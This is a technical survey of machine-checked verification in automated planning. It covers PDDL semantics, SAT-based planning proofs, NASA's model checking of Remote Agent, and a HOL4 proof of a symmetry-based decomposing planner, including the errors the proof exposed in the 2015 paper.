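# Machine-checked verification of planning and task decomposition in AI agents

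## Planning problems, proof assistants and what can be verified

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, programs that take a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and return a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. NASA has used planners to command spacecraft, where a bad plan can damage hardware and no engineer is near enough to step in. Many planners handle large problems by splitting them into smaller ones and combining the partial solutions, which can introduce errors that are easy to miss. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check a mathematical proof step by step, to prove planning routines correct.

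### A delivery problem

A van and a parcel are at a depot, and the parcel has to get to a house. Five true-or-false variables describe the situation: *van at depot*, *van at house*, *parcel at depot*, *parcel in van* and *parcel at house*. A state gives every variable a value. In the initial state, *van at depot* and *parcel at depot* are true and the rest are false. Each action has a precondition, which must hold for the action to work, and an effect, which lists what the action changes.

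| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| load | van at depot, parcel at depot | parcel in van; no longer at depot |
| drive out | van at depot | van at house; no longer at depot |
| unload | van at house, parcel in van | parcel at house; no longer in van |
| drive back | van at house | van at depot; no longer at house |

The goal is for *parcel at house* to be true. This leaves the van's final position open, so the goal describes a set of states. The sequence load, drive out, unload is a plan.

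Abdulaziz, Gretton and Norrish (2019), in *A Verified Compositional Algorithm for AI Planning*, put these notions into a form that a machine can reason about. A state *x* is a finite map from variables to values. An action is a pair (*p*, *e*) of such maps, precondition and effect. A planning problem is a triple (*I*, *δ*, *G*): initial state, set of actions, goal. Executing an action gives

ex(*x*, (*p*, *e*)) = *e* ⊎ *x* if *p* ⊆ *x*, and *x* otherwise,

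where *p* ⊆ *x* means that the state agrees with the precondition, and *e* ⊎ *x* is the old state with the effect written over it. A sequence *π* solves the problem if all its actions come from *δ* and *G* ⊆ ex(*I*, *π*), that is, if the goal holds in the state that *π* produces.

Because of the "otherwise" in this definition, an action whose precondition fails is not an error and leaves the state unchanged. The sequence unload, load, drive out, unload therefore also solves the delivery problem, although the first unload does nothing. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge that this convention is somewhat unusual for classical planning, in which every action has one certain outcome. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2021) uses a stricter definition of a valid plan, in which every action must be executable when its turn comes, so the four-step sequence fails. Both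 definitions are workable, but a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Preconditions and effects of this kind go back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. The name later passed from the program to its input language. Most planners today read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues first wrote in 1998 so that the entrants to a planning competition could all work on the same problems. PDDL separates the domain, meaning what all problems of a family share, from the particular problem with its initial state and goal. In PDDL the load action looks like this:

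```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p)
  :precondition (and (van-at-depot) (parcel-at-depot ?p))
  :effect (and (parcel-in-van ?p) (not (parcel-at-depot ?p))))
```

The symbol ?p stands for any parcel, so the same four lines work for any number of parcels. Proofs require the language to have an exact meaning as well as a syntax. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) defines this meaning for the STRIPS fragment of PDDL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

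### Too many states to list

If a planner could list all states and the transitions between them, it would only have to find a path in a graph. But *n* true-or-false variables allow 2^*n* combinations of values, so the list quickly becomes too long. The delivery problem has 32 combinations. With twenty parcels, it would need 62 variables and have about 4.6 × 10^18 combinations, which would take a computer about 146 years to list at a billion per second.

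Most of those combinations are impossible, such as those that put a parcel in three places at once. The van can bring about only 2 × 3^20 situations, roughly seven billion, which a large machine could still handle. For a hundred parcels, the same count is about 10^48. Because of this growth, called state explosion, planners work from a factored transition system, which describes the state space compactly using variables and actions, and try never to list every state.

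A large state space is also a reason to decompose a planning problem. Delivering one parcel involves only six sensible states, so a planner can solve that problem once and repeat the solution for each of the twenty parcels, changing only the parcel's name, without searching the large state space. Each copy must end with the van driving back to the depot, because the next copy can't load its parcel unless the van is there. Without that step, the first copy leaves the van at the house and the second load fails. If actions with failed preconditions do nothing, the van stays at the house for the rest of the sequence and nineteen parcels remain at the depot.

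The repaired plan has 80 actions, while a planner that considered all the parcels together could do the job in 41, with a single trip. The longer plan is less efficient but still correct. It is harder to state which conditions make a join safe for every problem, including those that nobody has tried.

### Proof assistants and model checkers

In a proof assistant, people or other software write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and the assistant checks every step. HOL4, Isabelle/HOL, Lean and Agda are proof assistants. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, which Abdulaziz and Kurz describe as roughly a combination of functional programming and logic. An author can write a planning routine as a function and prove theorems about it in the same language, and Isabelle can then export the function as ordinary program code.

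Confidence in Isabelle's proof checking depends on a small part of the system, the kernel. The kernel implements the inference rules of the logic, and the programming language around it prevents other components from creating theorems any other way. Many tools built on top of the kernel help users search for proofs and write definitions conveniently. If a bug in one of these tools produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem.

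Even in the delivery problem, a proof can establish more than testing. Suppose we want to show that after any sequence of actions the parcel is in exactly one of its three places. The four actions form 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences of length ten. A tester could run them all and still not be certain about length eleven, whereas a proof by induction covers every length. The claim holds in the initial state. If it holds at some point, it also holds after one more action, because load moves the parcel from depot to van, unload moves it from van to house, driving leaves it where it was, and an action with a failed precondition changes nothing. The HOL4 development of Abdulaziz and colleagues contains a general theorem with a similar structure. For any system, any valid state (one that gives values to exactly the system's variables) and any sequence of the system's actions, the resulting state is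 also valid. Theorems about a planner go further and cover all planning problems at once.

A model checker automatically searches the reachable states of one finite model for a violation of a stated property. It does not perform induction, as Pecheur notes in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, so it can neither express nor prove the claim that a planning algorithm returns correct plans for problems of every size.

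### Four things to verify

"Verified planning" can mean verifying a domain model, a single plan, one answer that a planner backs with a certificate, or the planning algorithm, and the guarantees differ a good deal.

A domain model can be wrong about the world. If its author forgets to require *van at house* in the precondition of unload, a correct planner will return the plan load, unload, in which the parcel reaches the house without the van leaving the depot. No theorem about the planner rules this out, because the plan solves the problem as written.

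*Automated Testing of Planning Models*, by Havelund, Groce and colleagues, describes a model of a rover that drills, stores the data in a buffer and sends them to a spacecraft. The researchers used the model checker Spin to look for a plan that ends in a transmission. Spin found one in which the rover transmits before it has drilled anything, because the model did not require the buffer to be full. After they added that condition, Spin found no plan, because drilling and sending used 100 units of power, while the rover started with 75, could gain 25 by charging and was not allowed to fall below 10. Spin found an acceptable plan only after they had also corrected the power figures.

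A single plan is much easier to check. A validator starts in the initial state, applies the actions one by one, tests each action's preconditions and compares the final state with the goal. Abdulaziz and Lammich provide such a validator, with a machine-checked proof of its correctness, and a checker for badly formed problem descriptions. Each validation result applies only to the plan that was checked.

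When a planner reports that no plan exists, there is nothing to execute, but researchers have devised certificates that the planner can output instead. A certificate is data that a separate program uses to confirm the answer, so the user has to trust only that program, which should be far simpler than the planner. Abdulaziz and Kurz point out a theoretical limit on this approach. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Short certificates would exist for all unsolvable planning problems only if the complexity classes NP and PSPACE were equal, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not. In the worst case, therefore, checking a certificate takes about as long as planning did.

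Proving the algorithm correct covers every answer in advance. A planner is sound if every plan it returns solves the given problem, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returns a plan is sound. If a planner is also complete, its answer "no plan" means that none exists. Aspen, the planner that commanded NASA's Earth Observer 1 satellite, searches only a small part of the possibilities for speed, and Havelund and colleagues warn that when it returns nothing, one cannot conclude that there is no plan. Certificates do not help here, since a planner that fails to find an existing plan has no answer to certify.

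Abdulaziz and Kurz prove both properties for plans of limited length. Their program translates the question of whether a plan of at most *h* steps exists into a formula of propositional logic, and a SAT solver searches for a satisfying assignment, meaning values that make the formula true. Their soundness theorem guarantees that any sequence of actions the program successfully decodes from a solver's assignment is a valid plan. Their completeness theorem guarantees that if a valid plan of at most *h* steps exists and the translation succeeds, the formula has a satisfying assignment. For the delivery problem, the formula has no satisfying assignment at *h* = 2 but has one at *h* = 3. A negative result at some *h* excludes only plans of up to *h* steps. Excluding all plans also requires a theorem that bounds the length of a shortest plan.

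### Model checking before the planner proofs

For about two decades, formal methods in planning meant model checking of domain models and plans. Much of the work concerned Remote Agent, control software with a planner that NASA flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Pecheur reports an early experiment in which NASA researchers translated a small planning model of an autonomous robot by hand for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. The fastest of the three, SMV, needed 0.05 seconds. The researchers had to leave out the model's timing information because none of the three could represent it. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, switched to a model checker that handles time, but their translation worked well only for models of limited size and complexity. Size remained a difficulty in later work. Havelund and colleagues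 used Spin to check the Earth Observer 1 model for conflicts over the satellite's data recorder. They explored 2.5 billion states, only part of the state space, in 2.6 days on one processor and found no conflict.

Remote Agent also provides the best argument for such checks, though it concerns the Executive, the software that carries out plans. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that Spin found five errors in part of the Executive in 1997. Two years later, less than a day after Remote Agent took control of the probe, the Executive froze because two concurrent processes were each waiting for the other. The cause was an error of the same form as one of the five, in code that programmers wrote after the 1997 check had ended. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never triggered it.

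Pecheur had already suggested that application developers should check their own models. He thought theorem proving was the better tool for the underlying reasoning engine, an essentially sequential algorithm that many applications share. The engine's designers would have to do that work only once. According to Abdulaziz and colleagues, their 2019 HOL4 proof was the first such verification of a planning algorithm.

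## A decomposing planner proved correct in HOL4

*Exploiting Symmetries by Planning for a Descriptive Quotient* (Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton, 2015) describes a planner for problems in which many objects play the same role. The planner reduces the problem to one such object, solves that smaller problem once and copies the plan for each of the others. Four years later, the same three researchers published a HOL4 proof about the copying step, which gives exact conditions under which the copies, run one after another, solve the original problem.

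### One package instead of forty-two

Gripper is a benchmark from the International Planning Competition in which a robot with a left and a right gripper must carry *N* packages from one room to another. The packages are interchangeable, and so are the grippers, since swapping "left" and "right" throughout the problem description leaves it unchanged. Abdulaziz and colleagues reduce Gripper to a problem with one package and one gripper, which they call the descriptive quotient. Its goal is to have the package in the other room and the robot back in the first room with its gripper empty. The plan has four actions: pick up, move, put down, move back. Repeating this plan once for each package solves the whole problem.

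The quotient has only six states, because the package is in one of three places and the robot in one of two rooms. A breadth-first search (which examines states in order of distance from the start) expands all six. Abdulaziz and colleagues compare this with about 60,000 states for orbit search, then the leading way to exploit symmetry in planning. They say the problem had 20 packages, but this looks like a slip. The 60,000 figure is for Gripper instance number 20, which has 42 packages according to their 2015 paper.

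The 60,000 figure comes from *Exploiting Problem Symmetries in State-Based Planners* (Pochter, Zohar and Rosenschein, 2011). Orbit search works on the full problem but treats symmetric states as one. For each state it reaches, it computes a standard representative of all the states symmetric to it, and it skips the state if that representative has come up before. On Gripper instance 7, their search needed 10.1 million expansions without symmetry and 1,720 with it. Their blind search solved 7 of the 20 instances without symmetry and all 20 with it.

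In 2015, Abdulaziz and colleagues called the comparison "admittedly unfair". Orbit search can find a shortest plan, whereas the quotient retains only plans that deal with one package at a time. For 42 packages, the joined plan has 168 actions, but a robot that fills both grippers on every trip needs only 125. Gripper is also a favourable benchmark for the method. In Mprime, another benchmark, the largest instance that orbit search had solved took 203,000 expansions with the quotient and 438,000 with orbit search.

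Running times also improved, though more modestly. Abdulaziz and colleagues solved the quotients with an existing planner, LAMA, and compared the whole procedure with LAMA on the original problems. For the 42-package Gripper, the procedure took less than a second, while LAMA alone took about 28 seconds. Over the 430 benchmark problems that both could solve, planning through the quotient was faster in 68%, at least twice as fast in 15%, and at least twice as slow in 2%.

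### Finding the quotient and its copies

The 2015 planner starts by looking for symmetries. It turns the problem description into a graph, with vertices for the variables, actions, initial state and goal, and runs a standard tool for finding graph symmetries. This divides the variables into orbits. Two variables share an orbit if some renaming puts one in the other's place without changing the problem. In the delivery problem with twenty parcels, the variables *parcel 1 in van*, *parcel 2 in van* and so on form one orbit, and *van at depot* is an orbit by itself. Replacing each variable by its orbit reduces 62 variables to five and gives the delivery problem with one parcel.

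To get from the quotient back to the real problem, the planner picks one variable from every orbit. Such a choice is called an instantiation. One instantiation gives the delivery of parcel 1, and another gives the delivery of parcel 2. Some choices are invalid because they produce actions that the real problem does not contain. For example, picking *parcel 1 in van* together with *parcel 2 at house* would turn unload into an action that removes parcel 1 from the van and puts parcel 2 at the house. The planner therefore starts with a goal variable, uses Z3, a solver for logical constraints, to complete the choice so that only real actions result, and repeats this until the instantiations include every goal.

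Sometimes no suitable choice exists. If one action mentions two variables from the same orbit, an instantiation can keep only one of them, so it loses the action. The planner then splits the orbit to separate such variables and tries again. This made the method work on four more sets of benchmarks.

Abdulaziz and colleagues proved that a general graph version of the instantiation task is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. But the planner performs the task only once per problem, while orbit search has to find a representative for every state, which is also NP-hard. In practice, orbit search uses an approximation that fails to prune some symmetric states. In the 2015 experiments, splitting orbits and finding instantiations took about 3% of total running time.

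The HOL4 proof covers none of this machinery. It takes the quotient, a plan for it and the list of instantiations as inputs, and its theorems describe the result of running the copied plans in sequence.

### What a plan needs from its starting state

The plan for parcel 2 is made for the initial state, before anything has moved. By the time it runs, parcel 1 is at the house and the van has been driven. The proof must therefore show which parts of the initial state a plan relies on.

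Abdulaziz and colleagues define the needed assignments of a problem Π as those initial values that also appear in the precondition of some action or in the goal:

N(Π) = (pre(*δ*) ∩ *I*) ∪ (*G* ∩ *I*),

where pre(*δ*) collects the preconditions of all the actions. The one-parcel delivery has two of them, *van at depot* and *parcel at depot*, both true. The other three variables start as false, and no precondition or goal asks for any of them to be false.

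A plan for Π reaches the goal of Π from any state that contains N(Π), even if that state differs from *I* on everything else. This is because each precondition that the plan relies on was either established by an earlier action or true from the start, and in the second case it is a needed assignment by definition. The same reasoning covers the goals.

The HOL4 version of this proposition also requires that every action's precondition be satisfied when the plan runs from N(Π) alone. An action whose precondition fails does nothing here, so a plan can contain steps that have no effect in one state but take effect in another. The 2015 paper omitted this condition, so the planner it described could go wrong.

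### When one plan can follow another

Suppose there is a plan for Π₁ and a plan for Π₂, and the plan for Π₁ runs first. The researchers say that Π₁ precedes Π₂, written here as Π₁ ▷ Π₂, if two equations hold:

*G*₁↾N(Π₂) = N(Π₂)↾Π₁

*G*₁↾Π₂ = *G*₂↾Π₁

The sign ↾ restricts a set of assignments to certain variables. The right side of the first equation, for instance, is the set of needed assignments of Π₂ whose variables also occur in Π₁. A plan for Π₁ could spoil these assignments, and the equation requires all of them to be goals of Π₁. The other equation requires the two problems to have the same goals for the variables they share.

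Suppose one van delivers two parcels, and let Π₁ be the delivery of parcel 1 and Π₂ the delivery of parcel 2. Π₂ requires the van to be at the depot. Because the van also occurs in Π₁, Π₁ can precede Π₂ only if *van at depot* is a goal of Π₁. If the only goal of Π₁ is for parcel 1 to be at the house, the left side of the first equation is empty and the right side is *van at depot*, so Π₁ does not precede Π₂. If *van at depot* is added to the goals of both problems, each precedes the other.

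The definition guarantees that if the needed assignments of Π₂ hold before a plan for Π₁ runs, they also hold afterwards. The plan can't change a needed variable that doesn't occur in Π₁. If the variable does occur in Π₁, its needed value is a goal of Π₁, so the plan achieves it.

The definition also ensures that if the goals reached by the earlier plan hold when a plan for Π₂ starts, they hold when it ends. This is because each goal of Π₁ either concerns a variable that Π₂ never touches or is also a goal of Π₂. The plan for Π₂ may temporarily break a shared goal, as when the van leaves the depot on its second trip but must be back by the end.

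### From two plans to many

The delivery problem with twenty parcels requires twenty plans in a row. Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper covers a list of problems in which each problem precedes all later ones. If a state agrees with all of their initial states, and each problem has a plan without idle steps, then running the plans in order from that state achieves every problem's goals.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list, and the empty case is trivial. The induction step adds a new problem Π to the front of a list for which the lemma already holds. It then merges the problems already on the list into one by combining their initial states, actions and goals. Π precedes each of these problems, and therefore precedes the merged problem. After the plan for Π has run, the needed assignments of the merged problem are still in place, so the remaining plans work as they would have from the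 initial state. They also leave the goals of Π intact.

The lemma applies to a given list of problems. To connect it with the problem Π that a user wants to solve, Abdulaziz and colleagues define a sub-problem of Π as a problem whose initial state is part of Π's initial state and whose actions all belong to Π. A list of sub-problems covers Π if every goal of Π is a goal of at least one of them.

The definition of a sub-problem deliberately does not restrict its goals, so a sub-problem can have a goal the user didn't ask for, such as returning the van to the depot. Without this freedom, neither of two deliveries using the same van could precede the other.

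Theorem 1 then applies to a list of sub-problems that covers Π, where each sub-problem precedes all later ones and has a plan. After the algorithm removes idle steps from these plans, their concatenation solves Π. The short proof uses the lemma, which applies because all the sub-problems start from parts of the same initial state. Their actions are actions of Π, so Π allows the joined sequence, and every goal of Π is also a goal of some sub-problem.

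The HOL4 development defines a function that removes idle steps from a plan. It goes through the plan from left to right and keeps an action only if its precondition holds in the state produced by the actions kept so far. Two small theorems establish that every remaining action's precondition holds when the action is executed and that the shortened plan ends in the same state as the original. The function takes time proportional to the length of the plan, which is negligible compared with the time spent searching for a plan.

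This step also makes the joined plan valid under the stricter definition that Abdulaziz and Kurz use, although this result is not part of the theorem. The assignments that each sub-plan needs hold when it starts, and all the remaining actions can execute from there.

### Copying a plan by renaming

Theorem 1 allows a different plan for each sub-problem. The planner computes only one plan, so the proof must also show that a copy of that plan solves the corresponding copy of the problem.

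An instantiation *t* is a function from the variables of the quotient to variables of the real problem. For example, it might send *parcel in van* to *parcel 7 in van*, and *van at depot* to itself. Applying *t* to a state means replacing each variable with its image and keeping the value. Abdulaziz and colleagues found this surprisingly challenging to define in HOL4. Because the renaming changes only the variables, the renamed state is the old one composed with the inverse of *t*, which exists only if *t* is one-to-one. If *t* sent both *parcel in van* and *parcel at depot* to the same variable, applying it to the initial state would make that variable both false and true.

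For one-to-one instantiations the development contains the theorem

ex(*t*(*x*), *t*(*π*)) = *t*(ex(*x*, *π*)).

Executing a renamed plan from a renamed state gives the same result as executing the original plan from the original state and then renaming the result. So if *π* solves the quotient, *t*(*π*) solves the renamed quotient. The needed variables carry over in the same way.

Instantiations must also be compatible, meaning that no two of them may send different quotient variables to the same real variable. Suppose one instantiation sent *van at depot* to some variable *w* and another sent *parcel in van* to *w*. *Van at depot* starts as true and *parcel in van* as false, so the two copies would give *w* different initial values. In 2015 the researchers had no reason to state either requirement, because their instantiations chose one variable from each orbit, and orbits don't overlap.

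### Leaving shared things as they were

Theorem 1 also requires each copy to precede all later ones, which means 861 pairwise conditions for 42 packages. Abdulaziz and colleagues replace these with one condition on the quotient.

They call a quotient variable common if at least two instantiations map it to the same real variable. In the delivery problem, the common variables are *van at depot* and *van at house*, because every copy uses the same van. A set of variables is sustainable if the goal gives each of them the value it has in the initial state. They prove that if the variables that are both common and needed are sustainable in the quotient, then any two different copies precede each other, so the copies can run in any order.

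Only *van at depot* is both common and needed. *Van at house* is common, but it starts false and no action requires it to be false.

The quotient computed from the orbits often does not satisfy the condition. In the one-parcel delivery, for example, it fails because the goal leaves the van's position open. Before the search for a plan, the algorithm therefore adds the initial value of every common and needed variable to the quotient's goal. Because it adds goals only for variables that were already needed, the new goals do not create new needed assignments that would require further goals. The development includes a proof that the augmented quotient satisfies the condition.

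Abdulaziz and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a problem with five true-or-false variables, *v*₁ to *v*₅. The first three start true and the other two false, and the goal is to make *v*₄ and *v*₅ true. The problem has three actions, which the researchers number. The names below are only an aid to reading.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| refill | none | *v*₃ true |
| make *v*₄ | *v*₁ and *v*₃ true | *v*₄ true, *v*₃ false |
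| make *v*₅ | *v*₂ and *v*₃ true | *v*₅ true, *v*₃ false |

The variable *v*₃ acts as a shared supply, which either "make" action uses up and refill restores. Swapping *v*₁ with *v*₂ and *v*₄ with *v*₅ leaves the problem unchanged, so the orbits are {*v*₁, *v*₂}, {*v*₃} and {*v*₄, *v*₅}. The quotient has one variable for each orbit, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. It starts with *p*₁ and *p*₂ true and *p*₃ false, its goal is *p*₃, and its two actions are refill and make *p*₃. Even in this small example, orbit search would reduce the original problem's eight connected states to six, and the quotient has only four.

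One instantiation, *t*, maps *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ to *v*₁, *v*₃, *v*₄, and another, *t*′, maps them to *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₅. Together the two copies cover the problem, since *v*₄ is a goal of one and *v*₅ is a goal of the other.

With the goal as it stands, the single action make *p*₃ solves the quotient. Its copies, make *v*₄ and make *v*₅, each solve their own sub-problem, but they fail when run in sequence because the first uses up *v*₃ and the second then does nothing.

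The needed variables of the quotient are *p*₁ and *p*₂, which start as true and occur as true in a precondition. The common variable is *p*₂, because both instantiations map it to *v*₃. (The printed examples have *p*₁ here, apparently a leftover from the 2015 paper, in which *p*₁ stood for the shared variable.) The problem is that *p*₂ is both common and needed but missing from the goal, so the algorithm adds "*p*₂ true" to the goal. The plan "make *p*₃" then no longer suffices, and a planner has to find the sequence "make *p*₃, refill". The table tracks *v*₃, *v*₄ and *v*₅ through both joined plans.

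| Joined plan | Action | *v*₃ | *v*₄ | *v*₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | (initial state) | true | false | false |
| without the added goal | make *v*₄ | false | true | false |
| | make *v*₅ (no effect) | false | true | false |
| with the added goal | make *v*₄ | false | true | false |
| | refill | true | true | false |
| | make *v*₅ | false | true | true |
| | refill | true | true | true |

The equations for ▷ agree with the table. The copy for *v*₅ needs *v*₂ and *v*₃, and of these only *v*₃ also occurs in the copy for *v*₄. Without the added goal, *v*₃ is not a goal of the copy for *v*₄, and the first equation fails. Once *v*₃ is a goal of both copies, both equations hold in either order. The last refill is unnecessary, but each copy has to return the supply because the method has no way to determine whether another copy follows.

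### The final theorem

The main theorem puts these parts together. Let Π be the given problem, Π′ the quotient, Π^q the quotient with its augmented goal, *π*^q a plan and ∆ a list of instantiations. The theorem has the following assumptions:

- Π′ is a valid problem, meaning that its initial state gives values to exactly the variables of its actions and its goal mentions no others.
- The instantiations in ∆ are all different, and each is one-to-one.
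- Different instantiations turn Π^q into different problems.
- No two instantiations send different quotient variables to the same variable of Π.
- The copies of Π^q cover Π.
- *π*^q solves Π^q.

Under these assumptions, if one renames *π*^q with each instantiation, removes idle steps from the copies and joins them, the resulting sequence solves Π.

The theorem does not assume symmetry. In 2015 the method applied only to quotients that came from orbits, whereas the theorem allows any quotient that meets the conditions, even one written by hand. Suppose the driver can also throw parcel 7 over the fence. Parcel 7 is then no longer interchangeable with the rest, so no orbit contains all twenty parcels. But a sub-problem need not use every action of Π, so the quotient with load, unload and the two drives still has a copy for each parcel, and the theorem still applies. The theorem also allows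 variables to take values of any type, not just true or false.

The result is a soundness theorem, so the original problem may have a solution even when the quotient has none. Suppose the user of the delivery service also wants the van to finish at the house. The quotient then has this goal, and the algorithm adds the goal *van at depot* because the copies share the van. The van can't finish in both places, so the quotient has no plan, although the van could deliver the twenty parcels and then park at the house. In their 2015 experiments, Abdulaziz and colleagues confirmed 120 cases in which the original problem had a solution and the quotient did not, compared with 439 problems that the method solved. A planner that uses this method therefore has to try the original problem when the quotient has no plan.

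The theorem also does not cover the programs that produce its inputs. The 2015 implementation is written in C++ and gets its symmetries, instantiations and quotient plans from three separate tools, all large and unverified. If the symmetry tool returned a wrong orbit, one of the theorem's assumptions might fail, most likely the one about covering, and the guarantee would no longer hold, without any warning. For a finite problem, a program could test each assumption before relying on the result. It could also pass the finished plan to a verified validator, such as that of Abdulaziz and Lammich, which does not use quotients.

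## Errors the proof exposed in the published planner

Abdulaziz and colleagues discovered an error in their 2015 paper on the quotient planner only when they formalised the algorithm in HOL4. Their theorem about joining copied plans, which supported the abstract's closing claim that "Our approach is sound", was false as stated. The formalisation also revealed a wrong definition of sub-problem and two conditions on instantiations that the theorem relied on but did not list.

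### A harmless step that stops being harmless

The main error concerns what Abdulaziz and colleagues call a spurious action, one whose precondition is false when the plan reaches it. Under their execution rule, such an action does nothing, so a quotient plan that contains one can still reach its goal. But the first copy of the plan changes the state before the second copy runs, so the precondition may then be true and the action may take effect.

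Their counterexample adds two variables, *v*₆ and *v*₇, and two actions, here named arm and fire, to the five-variable problem that has the shared supply *v*₃. Both new variables start false.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| make *v*₄ | *v*₁ and *v*₃ true | *v*₄ true, *v*₃ false |
| make *v*₅ | *v*₂ and *v*₃ true | *v*₅ true, *v*₃ false |
| refill | none | *v*₃ true |
| arm | none | *v*₆ true |
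| fire | *v*₆ true | *v*₇ true |

The goal is for *v*₄, *v*₅ and *v*₆ to be true and *v*₇ false, so the system should end up armed but not fired. Once *v*₇ is true, no action makes it false.

Swapping *v*₁ with *v*₂ and *v*₄ with *v*₅ still leaves the problem unchanged, and *v*₃, *v*₆ and *v*₇ each form their own orbit. The quotient therefore has five variables. As before, *p*₁ stands for *v*₁ or *v*₂, *p*₂ for the supply *v*₃, and *p*₃ for *v*₄ or *v*₅. The new variables are *p*₄, which stands for *v*₆, and *p*₅, which stands for *v*₇. The quotient's goal requires *p*₃ and *p*₄ to be true and *p*₅ to be false, and the algorithm adds "*p*₂ true" because both copies need the supply. It adds nothing about *p*₄, which starts false but doesn't have to be false for any precondition or goal.

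One plan for this augmented quotient is make *p*₃, refill, fire, arm. Fire comes before arm, so it does nothing, and the other three actions achieve the goal. The table traces the two copies of the plan, run one after the other in the real problem.

| Copy | Action | *v*₃ | *v*₄ | *v*₅ | *v*₆ | *v*₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | (initial state) | true | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | make *v*₄ | false | true | false | false | false |
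| 1 | refill | true | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | fire (no effect) | true | true | false | false | false |
| 1 | arm | true | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | make *v*₅ | false | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | refill | true | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | fire | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| 2 | arm | true | true | true | true | true |

After six steps the goal holds. At the seventh step, *v*₆ is still true from the first copy, so fire sets *v*₇ to true and permanently ruins the plan. Running the copies in the other order fails in the same way. The example meets every assumption of the 2015 theorem: the quotient comes from the orbits, the copies cover the goal, and each copy restores the supply.

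### A plan can depend on a precondition being false

The needed assignments of a problem are the initial values that some precondition or goal requires. Fire was harmless only while *v*₆ was false, but no precondition or goal required *v*₆ to be false, so the needed assignments did not include that value. The first copy was therefore allowed to change *v*₆.

In 2015, Abdulaziz and colleagues wrote that the lemma about joining plans follows from "a simple inductive argument", which they did not spell out. The induction has to run a later plan in a state that may agree with the initial state only on the needed assignments. This isn't enough if the plan contains a spurious action, so the HOL4 version of the lemma assumes that plans contain no such actions.

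The researchers could have kept this assumption in the final theorem as a requirement on whichever planner solves the quotient. Instead, they changed the algorithm so that it no longer needs the assumption. Another repair, making every copy restore the values that had kept its spurious actions idle, would not work here because the quotient would have to end with *p*₄ false, while its goal requires *p*₄ to be true.

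### Removing the idle steps

The repair is the function that removes idle steps from a plan, which the HOL4 development calls rem-cless. It takes a state *x*, the list of actions kept so far and the actions still to examine. If the next action is *a* and *rest* is the remainder, then

rem-cless(*x*, *kept*, *a* :: *rest*) = rem-cless(*x*, *kept* ++ [*a*], *rest*) if pre(*a*) ⊆ ex(*x*, *kept*),

rem-cless(*x*, *kept*, *a* :: *rest*) = rem-cless(*x*, *kept*, *rest*) otherwise,

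and when no actions remain, the result is *kept*. Here :: puts an action at the front of a list and ++ joins two lists.

The algorithm applies the function to each copy, with that copy's needed assignments as *x* and an empty list as *kept*. For the first copy, *x* assigns true to *v*₁ and *v*₃ and false to *v*₇. The actions "make *v*₄" and "refill" pass the test. "Fire" fails because neither *x* nor any action kept so far makes *v*₆ true. "Arm" stays because it has no precondition. The function removes "fire" from the second copy for the same reason as in the first, and the joined plan of six actions solves the problem. Starting from the needed assignments gives the same result as starting from the full initial state, since any initial value that satisfies a precondition is a needed assignment by definition.

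Abdulaziz and colleagues state that rem-cless runs in linear time, but they do not prove it in HOL4, and executing the definition literally would be slower. To test each action, this would execute all the kept actions again from the start, which means about 500,000 executions for a plan of 1,000 useful actions. An implementation can run in linear time by keeping track of the current state. The difference hardly matters in practice, since in the 2015 experiments the planner that solved the quotient accounted for 99% of the running time in 79% of cases.

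The same function appears in an Isabelle/HOL library that Kurz and Abdulaziz (2026), in *Upper Bounding Diameters of State Spaces of Factored Transition Systems*, ported from the team's HOL4 work on plan length. There the hazard arises from projection, which deletes variables from a problem. In the delivery problem, the sequence load, unload leaves the parcel in the van, because the van is still at the depot and unload does nothing. If the two van variables are deleted, unload requires only that the parcel be in the van, so the same two actions deliver it. Several lemmas therefore assume that every precondition holds when its action runs. Kurz and Abdulaziz note that without this premise, an invalid sequence could be "suddenly valid after projection".

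### Sub-problems that start somewhere else

The other outright error was in the 2015 definition of a sub-problem. The definition required all of a sub-problem's variables and actions to belong to the larger problem, but it did not compare the initial values of those variables.

The delivery problem gives a counterexample to the 2015 theorem about joining plans for sub-problems. Suppose a second problem has the same variables, actions and goal, but the van starts at the house with the parcel already loaded. Under the 2015 definition, this is a sub-problem of the delivery and covers its only goal. The single action unload solves the second problem, so the theorem implies that unload also solves the original delivery, even though the parcel is still at the depot.

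Abdulaziz and colleagues describe the fault as a conflict between sub-problems. One sub-problem might start with the van at the depot and another with the same van at the house, but the joining lemma requires a single state that agrees with both. The corrected definition requires each sub-problem's initial state to be part of the whole problem's initial state.

This mistake, unlike the spurious action, could not have led the 2015 planner to a wrong plan. A symmetry leaves the initial state unchanged, so variables in the same orbit start with the same value. The copy therefore starts from part of the real initial state, whichever of these variables the instantiation uses. The 2015 proof of the final theorem mentions this fact, so the researchers evidently had the right notion in mind but wrote down a weaker one.

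### Conditions that symmetry had supplied

Omitting the two conditions on instantiations was less serious, because instantiations chosen from orbits always meet them. The first condition is that each instantiation is one-to-one, and the second is that no two instantiations send different quotient variables to the same real variable. The 2015 definition describes such a choice as "injective", meaning one-to-one, but the theorem does not list this as an assumption. The proof of the final theorem also uses the second condition, which the theorem does not list either.

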